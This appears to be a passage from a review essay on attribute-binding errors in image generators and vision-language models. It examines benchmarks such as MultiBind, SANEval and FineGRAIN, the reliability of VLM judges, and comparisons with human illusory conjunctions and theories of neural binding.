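### Comparing each person with all the others

In *MultiBind*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) separate these errors by comparing each generated person with everyone in a real photograph. They used 508 photographs of two to four people. For each person, they made a reference picture with the same face and clothes but a standard pose and expression. The generator has to reconstruct the photograph from these pictures, the empty background and a prompt of about 474 words describing "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on. It should take faces and clothes from the reference pictures,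 and poses and expressions from the prompt.

Specialised networks then measure similarity in face, appearance, pose and expression. For each of these,

Δ[i,j] = S_gen[i,j] − S_orig[i,j]

S_gen[i,j] is the similarity between the generated person in place i and original person j, and S_orig[i,j] is the similarity between original people i and j. Subtracting S_orig accounts for people who already look alike. Two football players in the same kit, for example, are similar before generation, so only an increase in similarity suggests confusion.

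For appearance, a generated person counts as consistent with the original if Δ[i,i] is at least −0.37, and as confused with person j if Δ[i,j] is at least 0.11. In this invented example, the original Alice and Bob have a similarity of 0.4 to each other and 1 to themselves. The rows show four people a generator might draw in Alice's place.

| Similarity to Alice | Similarity to Bob | Δ for Alice | Δ for Bob | Result |
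|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.20 | +0.05 | Success |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.50 | −0.05 | Drift: resembles neither |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.55 | +0.40 | Confused: resembles Bob |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.30 | Confused: resembles both |

Every person falls under success, drift or confusion, so these three rates add up to 100%. Tian and colleagues also look for patterns across the whole image:

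- Swap: someone is confused, but no generated person matches two originals, and no original matches two generated people.
- Dominance: all the generated people match the same original, which is a form of leakage.
- Blending: at least one generated person matches two or more originals.

Under this definition, an image counts as a swap even if Alice gets Bob's jacket and Bob gets a jacket that nobody wore. The method also normally matches people by their order from left to right. If a generator draws Alice and Bob with the right faces and clothes but in each other's places, all their attributes appear to have swapped.

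### The strongest and weakest generators

Tian and colleagues tested six generators. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the highest success rate on all four attributes, with GPT-Image-1.5 usually close behind. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 had the lowest success rate on appearance and pose. Success, confusion and drift are percentages of people, while the last three columns are percentages of images.

| Attribute and model | Success | Confused | Drift | Swap | Dominance | Blending |
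|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, Nano Banana Pro | 84.0 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 25.3 |
| Face, Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7 | 36.2 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.7 | 31.5 |
| Appearance, Nano Banana Pro | 95.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Appearance, Qwen-Image-Edit | 48.4 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 8.4 | 24.9 |
| Pose, Nano Banana Pro | 68.0 | 1.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Pose, Qwen-Image-Edit | 40.4 | 5.5 | 54.1 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
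| Expression, Nano Banana Pro | 95.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| Expression, Qwen-Image-Edit | 68.1 | 29.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 43.4 |

Nearly all the pose failures are drift rather than misbinding. By contrast, Qwen-Image-Edit rarely loses the right expression completely but often mixes in someone else's. Its swap rates are high for both faces and appearance, so whole people may have traded places in some images.

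Two other generators did poorly on faces for different reasons. Seedream 4.5 confused 36.1% of faces and drifted on 5.3%, while HunyuanImage-3.0 confused 15.6% and drifted on 45.6%. HunyuanImage's lower rate of confusion does not show better binding, because a face that resembles nobody in the photograph cannot be confused with anyone. HunyuanImage had the lowest success rate on faces but came second of the six on FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones.

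A generated face counts as consistent if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.09, and Nano Banana Pro averaged only 0.34. Tian and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched human labels, but an 84% success rate still doesn't mean that 84% of the faces are good likenesses. The rates also don't correct for chance resemblance. Comparing each generated face with people from unrelated photographs would show how often a face that has drifted from the original happens to resemble someone else.

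Nano Banana Pro also made the reference pictures, which could have given it an advantage. In a test on fewer photographs, Tian and colleagues remade the references with GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro still ranked at or near the top, and the generators did not consistently do better with their own references.

### Prompts with more objects

MultiBind mostly tests whether a generator mixes up reference pictures. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses text prompts alone and varies the number of objects. A detector finds each requested object, a vision-language model identifies its colour, shape or texture from a cropped picture, and a language model scores the answer from 0 to 1. The table shows scores averaged across six commercial generators, including GPT Image 1, Nano Banana and Imagen 4.0 Ultra.

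| Objects in the prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 3–5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 6–10 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| More than 10 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The colour score is only 0.63 even when the prompt asks for a single object, which can't take its colour from another requested object. Adding a second object lowers the score by just 0.03, so most of the shortfall on short prompts must have causes other than misbinding. The decline on longer prompts is also ambiguous, because an object scores zero both when the generator leaves it out and when the detector misses it.

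Human ratings were much higher than SANEval's scores. GPT Image 1 scored 0.97 for colour and 0.85 for shape from human raters, but 0.59 and 0.30 from SANEval. Across 500 pictures, SANEval's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with the rounded average human rating and 0.10 with the unrounded average. All six generators scored lower on every attribute with more than ten objects than with one, but SANEval's scores are too unreliable to show how much of that decline people would notice.

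*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with about 30 prompts, such as "a miniature red sheep driving a white car", for each kind of binding, and had people judge every picture. Four models got the colours right on 93–97% of prompts, but Stable Diffusion XL, the oldest, did so on only 40%. Shapes and textures were harder. The best model got 60% of the shape prompts right and the worst got 3%, while scores for textures ranged from 23% to 63%.

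These newer open models therefore mostly gave colours to the right objects when there were only a few, at least on this small set of prompts. Low scores for shape are weaker evidence of misbinding, because a model can also score low by failing to draw an unusual shape. For example, one prompt asks for a pyramid-shaped cloud above a circular lake, and a model might draw an ordinary cloud without giving the pyramid shape to the lake.

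### Judges that misbind

Judging pictures by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use vision-language models (VLMs) as judges. But VLMs can also confuse objects in crowded pictures, and even occasional mistakes can distort an estimate of a rare error. Suppose a generator swaps colours in 5% of pictures, and a judge gets the pairing backwards in 10% of both correct and swapped pictures. The judge reports swaps in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of pictures, and about two thirds of these reports are false.

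The prompt can also bias a judge. Hayes and colleagues found that, for some kinds of error, a VLM was more likely to call a picture correct if it was given the prompt. VQAScore, which estimates how likely a picture is to match a given text, matched human judgments on 57.7% of pictures overall and 84% for colour binding. The FineGRAIN judge asks a VLM specific questions about the picture, then has a language model compare the answers with the prompt. It matched human judgments 67.4% of the time overall.

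Pramanik and colleagues ask "What color is the dress?" without mentioning the requested colour, which reduces the risk of an answer that merely agrees with the question. Cropping the picture to one object should also help, although the crop can still include part of another object.

MultiBind's similarity scores matched human labels better than VLM judges did in seven of eight comparisons. Tian and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For detecting when someone had taken on another person's appearance, MultiBind scored 0.90, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.76 and GPT-5.2 0.72. For poses, GPT-5.2 scored 0.48, slightly below chance. Gemini beat MultiBind only at checking that a person had kept the right expression, by 0.84 to 0.80.

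Liang and colleagues compared judges with people who chose between two pictures for each of 2,000 prompts. Their best judge was a VLM trained on expert reviews to explain each deduction from its score. When it preferred one picture, it agreed with people 71% of the time, compared with 65% for VQAScore. Its ranking of 16 generators had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. Averaging over many prompts cancels random mistakes, so a judge can rank generators well even if it is often wrong about individual pictures. These tests measured overall agreement with the prompt, so they do not show how well the judge detects swaps.

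### Text encoder or attention

A generator could lose track of which attribute belongs to which subject when it encodes the prompt or when it draws the picture. In a common design, a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and attention layers carry information from these vectors to regions of the picture. For "a red square and a blue circle", the encoder might add information about blue to the vector for "square". The generator would then draw a blue square even if the attention layers carried each vector's information to the correct region.

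Alternatively, the encoder might encode the prompt correctly, but the attention might send the colours to the wrong regions. If the square's region attends mostly to "blue" and the circle's region mostly to "red", the colours swap. If both regions attend mostly to "red", red leaks to the circle. If both attend equally to the two colours, the colours may blend.

SynGen, a method from 2023, tries to correct the attention during generation. It uses the grammar of the prompt to find which words belong together. For "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", it adjusts the generator so that "pink" and "sunflower" affect the same region. Such a correction can improve binding, but that wouldn't show that attention caused the error, because the correction might be compensating for a poor text encoding.

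Koishigarina and colleagues' probes could read which attribute belongs to which subject from CLIP's text vectors, which is some evidence that CLIP-style text encoders keep this pairing on short prompts. A generator may still be unable to use it. Long prompts cause a different problem, because some text encoders accept as few as 77 tokens. Tian and colleagues left out several recent generators for this reason. Text beyond the limit doesn't affect the picture, which should cause omissions more than misbindings.

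MultiBind, SANEval, FineGRAIN and WeGenBench all evaluate finished pictures, so they cannot separate the two causes. Researchers could test this directly by collecting prompts that lead to swaps and training a probe to read each object's colour from the text encoder's output. If the probe gives the right colours even when the picture is wrong, the encoder has kept the pairing and the error probably arises later. They could then copy the attention weights from a correct picture into a failed one and check whether the colours return to the right objects.

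### Sparse codes for prompts

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, intervened on the output of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5. An ordinary SAE discovers its own latents, but they chose the concepts in advance, including "blond hair", "blue eyes", "holding a gun" and "on a boat". Each concept k has a block yₖ of ten learned numbers, which are the same in every prompt that contains the concept. The decoder rebuilds the prompt's embedding, the full set of vectors from the text encoder, as

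x̂ = Σₖ Wₖ ReLU(yₖ)

where the sum covers only the concepts in the prompt. They trained it on about 1,500 prompts. To edit a picture, they removed, added or replaced blocks, then gave the rebuilt embedding to the generator.

In one test, El Harzli and colleagues replaced brown hair with blond hair for blue-eyed girls in settings such as on horseback or on a boat. The training prompts had no blond, blue-eyed girls in those settings. The researchers report that hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. They also replaced guns with coffee or cola.

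These results show that the concepts can work in some new combinations, but the test was fairly easy. Blond hair and blue eyes appeared together in at least one other setting, a car. El Harzli and colleagues judged the pictures themselves. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

The prompts shown each describe only one person, so they do not test which person an attribute belongs to. The formula suggests that the method would fail such a test, because yₖ never changes and the reconstruction is a plain sum of fixed vectors. A blond girl with a gun beside a brown-haired girl with a coffee would have the same code as a blond girl with a coffee beside a brown-haired girl with a gun. El Harzli and colleagues suggest using more than ten numbers per concept to separate the concepts better, but this would not distinguish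 the two scenes. The method would need something like one slot per person, with blocks such as "blond hair on the girl on the left".

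## How machine binding errors compare with human ones

Healthy people mostly misbind features when they see a display only briefly, when a second task divides their attention, or when objects crowd together away from the centre of gaze. A vision language model (VLM) faces none of these conditions. It receives the whole picture, has no point of gaze, and can use the picture until it finishes answering. Its binding errors depend more on how many objects there are and how many features they share.

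Campbell and colleagues argue that VLMs fail in much the same way as people who have to respond quickly. They took the human results from earlier publications and did not test people on their own displays. Wick suggests that making a model answer without written reasoning is the closest equivalent to showing a person a display briefly.

### People and models on the same displays

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people and three small Google models the same pictures. Each picture had 4 to 256 objects, and the task was to say whether one of them was a plain yellow square (or a plain yellow cube, in the 3D versions). People could look for as long as they liked. The researchers ran the models in August 2025, and the models answered without reasoning.

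People and models did nine kinds of search, each in 2D and 3D. Across these 18 conditions, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82, and the models' error rates correlated at 0.91 with people's response times. When only the target was yellow, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of pictures of any size. When the target shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, their performance fell as objects were added, and error rates reached 40–50% in the more varied displays.

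People and models differ more than the correlations suggest. One condition hid the yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. Another replaced some of these with blue circles, keeping the total the same. With 128 objects, a person who ignores everything blue has 65 objects to check in the simpler display but 43 in the more varied one. The varied display was indeed easier for people, but it was harder for the models. People were also better at finding targets near the centre of the screen, whereas the target's position made little difference to the models' performance.

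*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* also tested people and models on the same trials, but on geometry, counting and mental rotation. In the geometry task, they picked which of six pictures broke a rule, such as one about right angles. Across 37 rules, the models tended to be less accurate on those that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). Burden and colleagues also compared models with people, but Zhang and colleagues note that Burden's study had a small human sample and scored only accuracy. None of these experiments asked people and models to report the colour and shape of several objects, which is how psychologists usually measure illusory conjunctions.

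### Misses, false alarms and guesses

A search experiment can still provide evidence of misbinding if it separates two kinds of error. Suppose the target is a red T, and the display has only red Ls and black Ts. An observer who mistakenly combines the red of an L with the shape of a T should report a target that isn't there. Treisman and Schmidt found that people made more of these false alarms when the display contained both of the target's features than when it contained only one.

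Wick's models almost never reported a target that was absent. GPT-4o's accuracy with 32 letters was 50%, so if it rarely made that error, it must have missed nearly all the targets that were present. Misbinding could cause a miss, for example if the red T seemed black, but it should also have led GPT-4o to report red Ts in displays that had none. GPT-4o's failure in this experiment therefore looks very different from an illusory conjunction.

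With 256 objects, Zhang and colleagues' models falsely reported a yellow square in more than half of the displays that had only yellow circles and blue squares. When all the objects were blue squares, the models' overall error rate was below 5%, so their false alarm rate can't have been above 10%. Misbinding predicts this pattern, and the gap between the two false alarm rates is much larger than the one Treisman and Schmidt found.

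But results from the 3D displays with a third kind of distractor, textured yellow cubes, point to another explanation. Those displays also had yellow spheres and plain blue cubes, so giving a sphere's colour to a blue cube would have created the target, a plain yellow cube. Yet the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, and they missed up to 79% of the targets that were present. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models defaulted to answering "present" or "absent" when a display was too complex. Defaulting to "present" could produce the false alarms without any misbinding.

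Questions about a particular object give clearer evidence. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, asked seven models 9,580 questions about photographs with groups of three to six similar objects, such as cars of different colours. They counted an error as a misbinding if the answer matched another object in the group. Misbindings averaged 19.8% of questions for the five open models and 7.6% for the two commercial ones.

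They did not correct these rates for guessing, as psychologists do by using reports of absent colours. Here is a rough version of the correction. If a model chooses from 11 colours and the group has three cars, two of the wrong colours are on other cars and eight are absent. We would then subtract a quarter of the rate of absent answers:

| Model | Matches another object | Matches no object in the group | Corrected misbinding |
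|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 7.1% | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.8% | 9.7% | 3.4 points |

The correction assumes 11 possible colours and guesses spread evenly across them. It removes about an eighth of the apparent misbinding in the weaker model but over 40% in the stronger one. It is probably still too small, because some questions ask where an object is. Almost any wrong position belongs to another object in the group, so a random wrong guess will almost always count as a misbinding.

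The models' misbindings resemble human crowding in that most came from an object next to the right one. The share was 77% to 85% in each model, whereas choosing at random among the other objects would give about 60% with groups of these sizes. Part of the excess may come from questions such as "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", where a model that just repeats "red" has named the colour of an adjacent car. Comparing only the questions that mention no neighbour would show how much of the excess remains.

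The published error rates for models are not corrected for guessing, so they are best read as upper limits, and comparing them with corrected human rates makes models look worse. Campbell and colleagues' error score for scene descriptions is even harder to compare because it does not separate misbindings from other mistakes.

### How the brain might bind features

People and models could make the same errors and still bind features in different ways. Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain binds them. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) reviews several of the proposals.

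One proposal is that neurons for features of the same object fire in step. In our first scene, the neurons for "red" and "square" would fire together, and those for "blue" and "circle" would fire together at a different moment. Researchers supported this by finding that neurons responding to overlapping parts of the visual field oscillated in step, while neurons without overlap did not. Critics replied that the animals were anaesthetised, that synchrony may develop too slowly for ordinary recognition, and that it could result from binding instead of causing it. Later studies partly answered the objection about timing. The proposal also doesn't explain how the right neurons come to fire together.

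Synchrony is similar to the binding IDs in language models. In both cases, two items are bound because they share a tag unrelated to their content. The tag is a firing time in the brain and a direction in activation space in the model. Timing would limit the number of tags in the brain. At 40 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so if groups of neurons have to fire at least 5 milliseconds apart, there is room for only five objects. Timing does not limit the number of directions in a transformer, although Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses binding IDs that are too close together.

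Another proposal is that some cells respond only to combinations of features. Cells at later stages of the visual system do respond to more complex patterns, and over larger areas. The usual objection is that the brain would need too many such cells, some of which might stay inactive for decades before their combination appeared. But Velik cites a calculation by Ghose and Maunsell suggesting that the visual cortex has enough neurons to represent every scene people can distinguish. Spreading each combination over many neurons also reduces the number needed, but similar objects seen together can then interfere. In neural networks, the nearest equivalent is CLIP's image vector, which is roughly a sum of one vector per object.

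Feature integration theory holds that attention to a location joins the features there. Evidence from the patients with parietal damage supports the theory, but fast searches for combinations of features are evidence against a strict version of it. Transformers also use location to keep features together, as with the commas in the small fact-retrieving transformer and the position IDs in VLMs.

Location alone can't explain how people keep track of an object that moves. *The Reviewing of Object Files* (Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, 1992) proposes that the visual system opens a temporary "file" for each object and updates it as the object moves or changes. In the experiments, letters appeared briefly in separate frames, and the empty frames then moved. When a letter reappeared, people named it faster if it was in its original frame than if it was in the other one. This shows that people's memory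 of the letter stayed linked to the frame as it moved, but it doesn't explain how the letter's features got into the right file.

Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a simpler mechanism, a small set of visual indices that point to objects without describing them. In a 1988 experiment with Ron Storm, people tracked up to five targets among ten identical moving objects, which they could not have told apart by their features. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) complicated the idea of a small, fixed set when they found that people could track up to eight objects if the objects moved slowly enough. Pylyshyn also found that people who tracked the targets well often forgot which target had which label, so pointing to an object does not guarantee that its properties stay attached to it.

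Visual indices are the closest match to the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL, since neither depends on what the object looks like. However, a visual index follows its object, while a position ID marks a place. Experiments with still pictures cannot show whether a model's markers stay with the objects or with their original locations. Researchers could test this with a video in which the red square and the blue circle trade places.

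These proposals are compatible. Velik thinks that the brain uses different mechanisms at different stages of processing and learning, though the support for this comes from computer simulations, not brain recordings. Transformers also mix positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

### The capacity argument

People can usually remember about seven random digits and can identify only about five or six different tones when they hear them one at a time. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller noted that such limits were similar but suspected a coincidence. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that the limits have a common cause, which should also apply to artificial networks.

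Their argument has three steps:

1. To deal with new combinations, a system has to reuse its representations of familiar features. It can then represent a blue star the first time it sees one.
2. Reusing features makes the codes for different objects more alike. A blue star and a blue circle share their code for "blue".
3. Codes that are alike are easier to confuse, especially when several are in use at once. The system can therefore handle only a few new objects at a time.

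Frankland and colleagues measure the similarity of two codes by the number of bits in which they differ. For N codes of K bits each, the smallest difference between any two can be at most

K − log₂N + 1

With 1,024 codes of 1,000 bits, the closest two codes differ by at most 1,000 − 10 + 1 = 991 bits. If each object instead has two features, colour and shape, with 32 possible values and 500 bits each, then objects of the same colour differ only in the bits that encode shape, and the closest two differ by at most 500 − 5 + 1 = 496 bits. With ten two-valued features of 100 bits each, objects that share nine features differ by at most 100 bits.

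The figure of 991 is too high, because in any set of 1,024 binary codes, the average pair can differ in only about 500 of 1,000 bits. But the same limit applies to each feature's codes, so sharing one of two features still roughly halves the distance.

To connect this with behaviour, Frankland and colleagues simulated several tasks in a network that stores pairings by strengthening the connections between active units. It retrieves a pairing by updating its units until they settle into a stable pattern. The network reported the number of objects in a display almost perfectly up to three, then became less accurate. The number of updates it needed rose in roughly the same way as people's response times.

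The argument also predicts that a system can escape the limit with enough practice by learning a separate code for a common combination, as people do when they remember a string of digits as a date. Such a code is easy to tell apart from others but does not help with new combinations. Frankland and colleagues cite the errors of VLMs as support for their account. They also cite evidence that networks trained to share representations between tasks are worse at doing several tasks at once, largely regardless of the network's size.

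The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they do not by themselves produce a limit of four or seven. A plain sum of features fails with two objects, so a system that handles three must have some way of binding them, and its limit depends on how well that binding works. In Frankland and colleagues' simulations, the limit comes from confusion within the associative memory. A transformer keeps many tokens separate and has long activation vectors, so it need not have the same limit.

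The argument also assumes a fixed code length. Frankland and colleagues acknowledge that longer codes can make up for greater similarity, but argue that people cannot lengthen their codes quickly enough to deal with something new.

Results from better models do not clearly refute the argument. GPT-5.5 can find one red T among 32 letters, but it may check the letters in sequence as it reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly as well without reasoning, which is harder to reconcile with the argument, though it might have learned a separate code for "red T" in training. The argument predicts very little if every failure can be explained by shared codes and every success by separate ones. To test it, researchers would have to measure the codes independently, as Haputhanthri and colleagues did for single objects, and then check whether models with more separate codes can handle more objects at once.

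Psychologists also disagree about what the human limit applies to. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer tested people's memory for word lists and found that they made more errors on longer lists, mostly by confusing the right word with another from the same list and rarely with a word that was not on it. Oberauer concluded that the limit is on bindings. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and argued that there is also a limit on the words themselves, which shows up when the same words recur from trial to trial. If Cowan is right, better binding alone would not remove the limit.

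### Attending to one object at a time

If objects interfere when a system processes them together, processing them separately should help. Frankland and colleagues think people do demanding tasks one step at a time because this helps the mind avoid confusion between shared representations.

Evidence from models partly supports this. Training Qwen2.5-VL to point to each object in turn improved its search and counting. Xu and colleagues tried cropping the picture around the relevant object, and telling models to list every object and its colour before answering. These methods helped only some of their models.

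However, attention may help people and models for different reasons. People usually move their eyes to the object they are attending to, which gives them a sharper image of it. When a VLM points, it goes back to the same image tokens, so it can only recover pairings that the image encoder kept. Cropping is more like an eye movement, because it gives the model a new image of the object. Even with attention, people can still misbind crowded letters away from the centre of gaze.

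Haputhanthri and colleagues also found that, before training, Qwen2.5-VL's attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. They interpret this as the interference that causes binding errors. But human attention also goes to such objects, and according to Guided Search, a leading theory of visual search, this is useful. For someone looking for a red T, it makes sense to check the red letters and the Ts first. So attention to similar objects is evidence of interference only if it also predicts which wrong answer the model gives.

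### Similar curves can have different causes

An increase in errors with more objects is weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism, because almost any imperfect observer would show it. Suppose an observer checks every object separately and mistakes each distractor for the target with a probability of 1%. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

for n distractors, which gives 4% for four, 28% for 32 and 92% for 256. Distractors that share a feature with the target look more like it, so the probability of confusing them would be higher and the curve steeper. This observer reproduces the effects of both number and similarity without ever moving a feature from one object to another.

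These correlations may show only that some tasks are harder than others for any system. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and models had difficulty with a plain yellow square among textured yellow squares, although it differs from them in a single feature. The geometry and mental rotation tasks do not require matching colours with shapes either, but the models again did worst where people were slowest. Campbell and colleagues found that even image generators became much less accurate when drawing six or more objects, although drawing objects is very different from seeing them.

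People and models often differ in the fine details of a curve, which are more informative. Wick compared the number of reasoning tokens with people's response times in an existing dataset of 75,910 trials. For GPT-5.5, the two correlated at 0.73 across 16 conditions. But each extra item slowed people down 2.8 times as much when the target was absent as when it was present, because they had to check more items before saying no. GPT-5.5 instead added more tokens per letter when the target was present (5.0) than when it was absent (2.9).

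This reversal does not always occur. When all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 used 3.8 more tokens per additional letter when the target was present and 12.5 more when it was absent, so the increase was larger for absent targets, as it is in humans. The number of tokens also depends on how the developer trained the model to reason, so neither pattern directly shows how the model searches.

Machine and human binding errors can be similar in detail but have different causes. When people recall colours from memory, they are more likely to swap similar items, which researchers have taken as a sign of a dedicated binding mechanism. *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits* (2026) describes a model of working memory that produces the same pattern with no separate rule for binding. *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap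 errors* (2025) argues that some human swaps may arise when people first store the items, while earlier work mostly attributed them to later stages. If researchers cannot infer the cause of human swaps from the pattern of errors, finding the same pattern in a model does not show that its errors have that cause.

The comparison also depends on whether its account of human vision is correct. Campbell and colleagues rely on Treisman's theory. If Rosenholtz is right that the errors come from peripheral vision and complex decisions, a VLM with no periphery could match the human curve for a different reason.

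A stronger test would show people and models the same coloured shapes and ask both to report every object. It would correct both sets of answers for guessing, and vary spacing, shared features and the number of objects separately. In the models, researchers could then change an object's position marker and check whether the predicted swap occurs. They cannot intervene as precisely in people's brains, but they could test whether the conditions that weaken the marker in a model also make people misbind.
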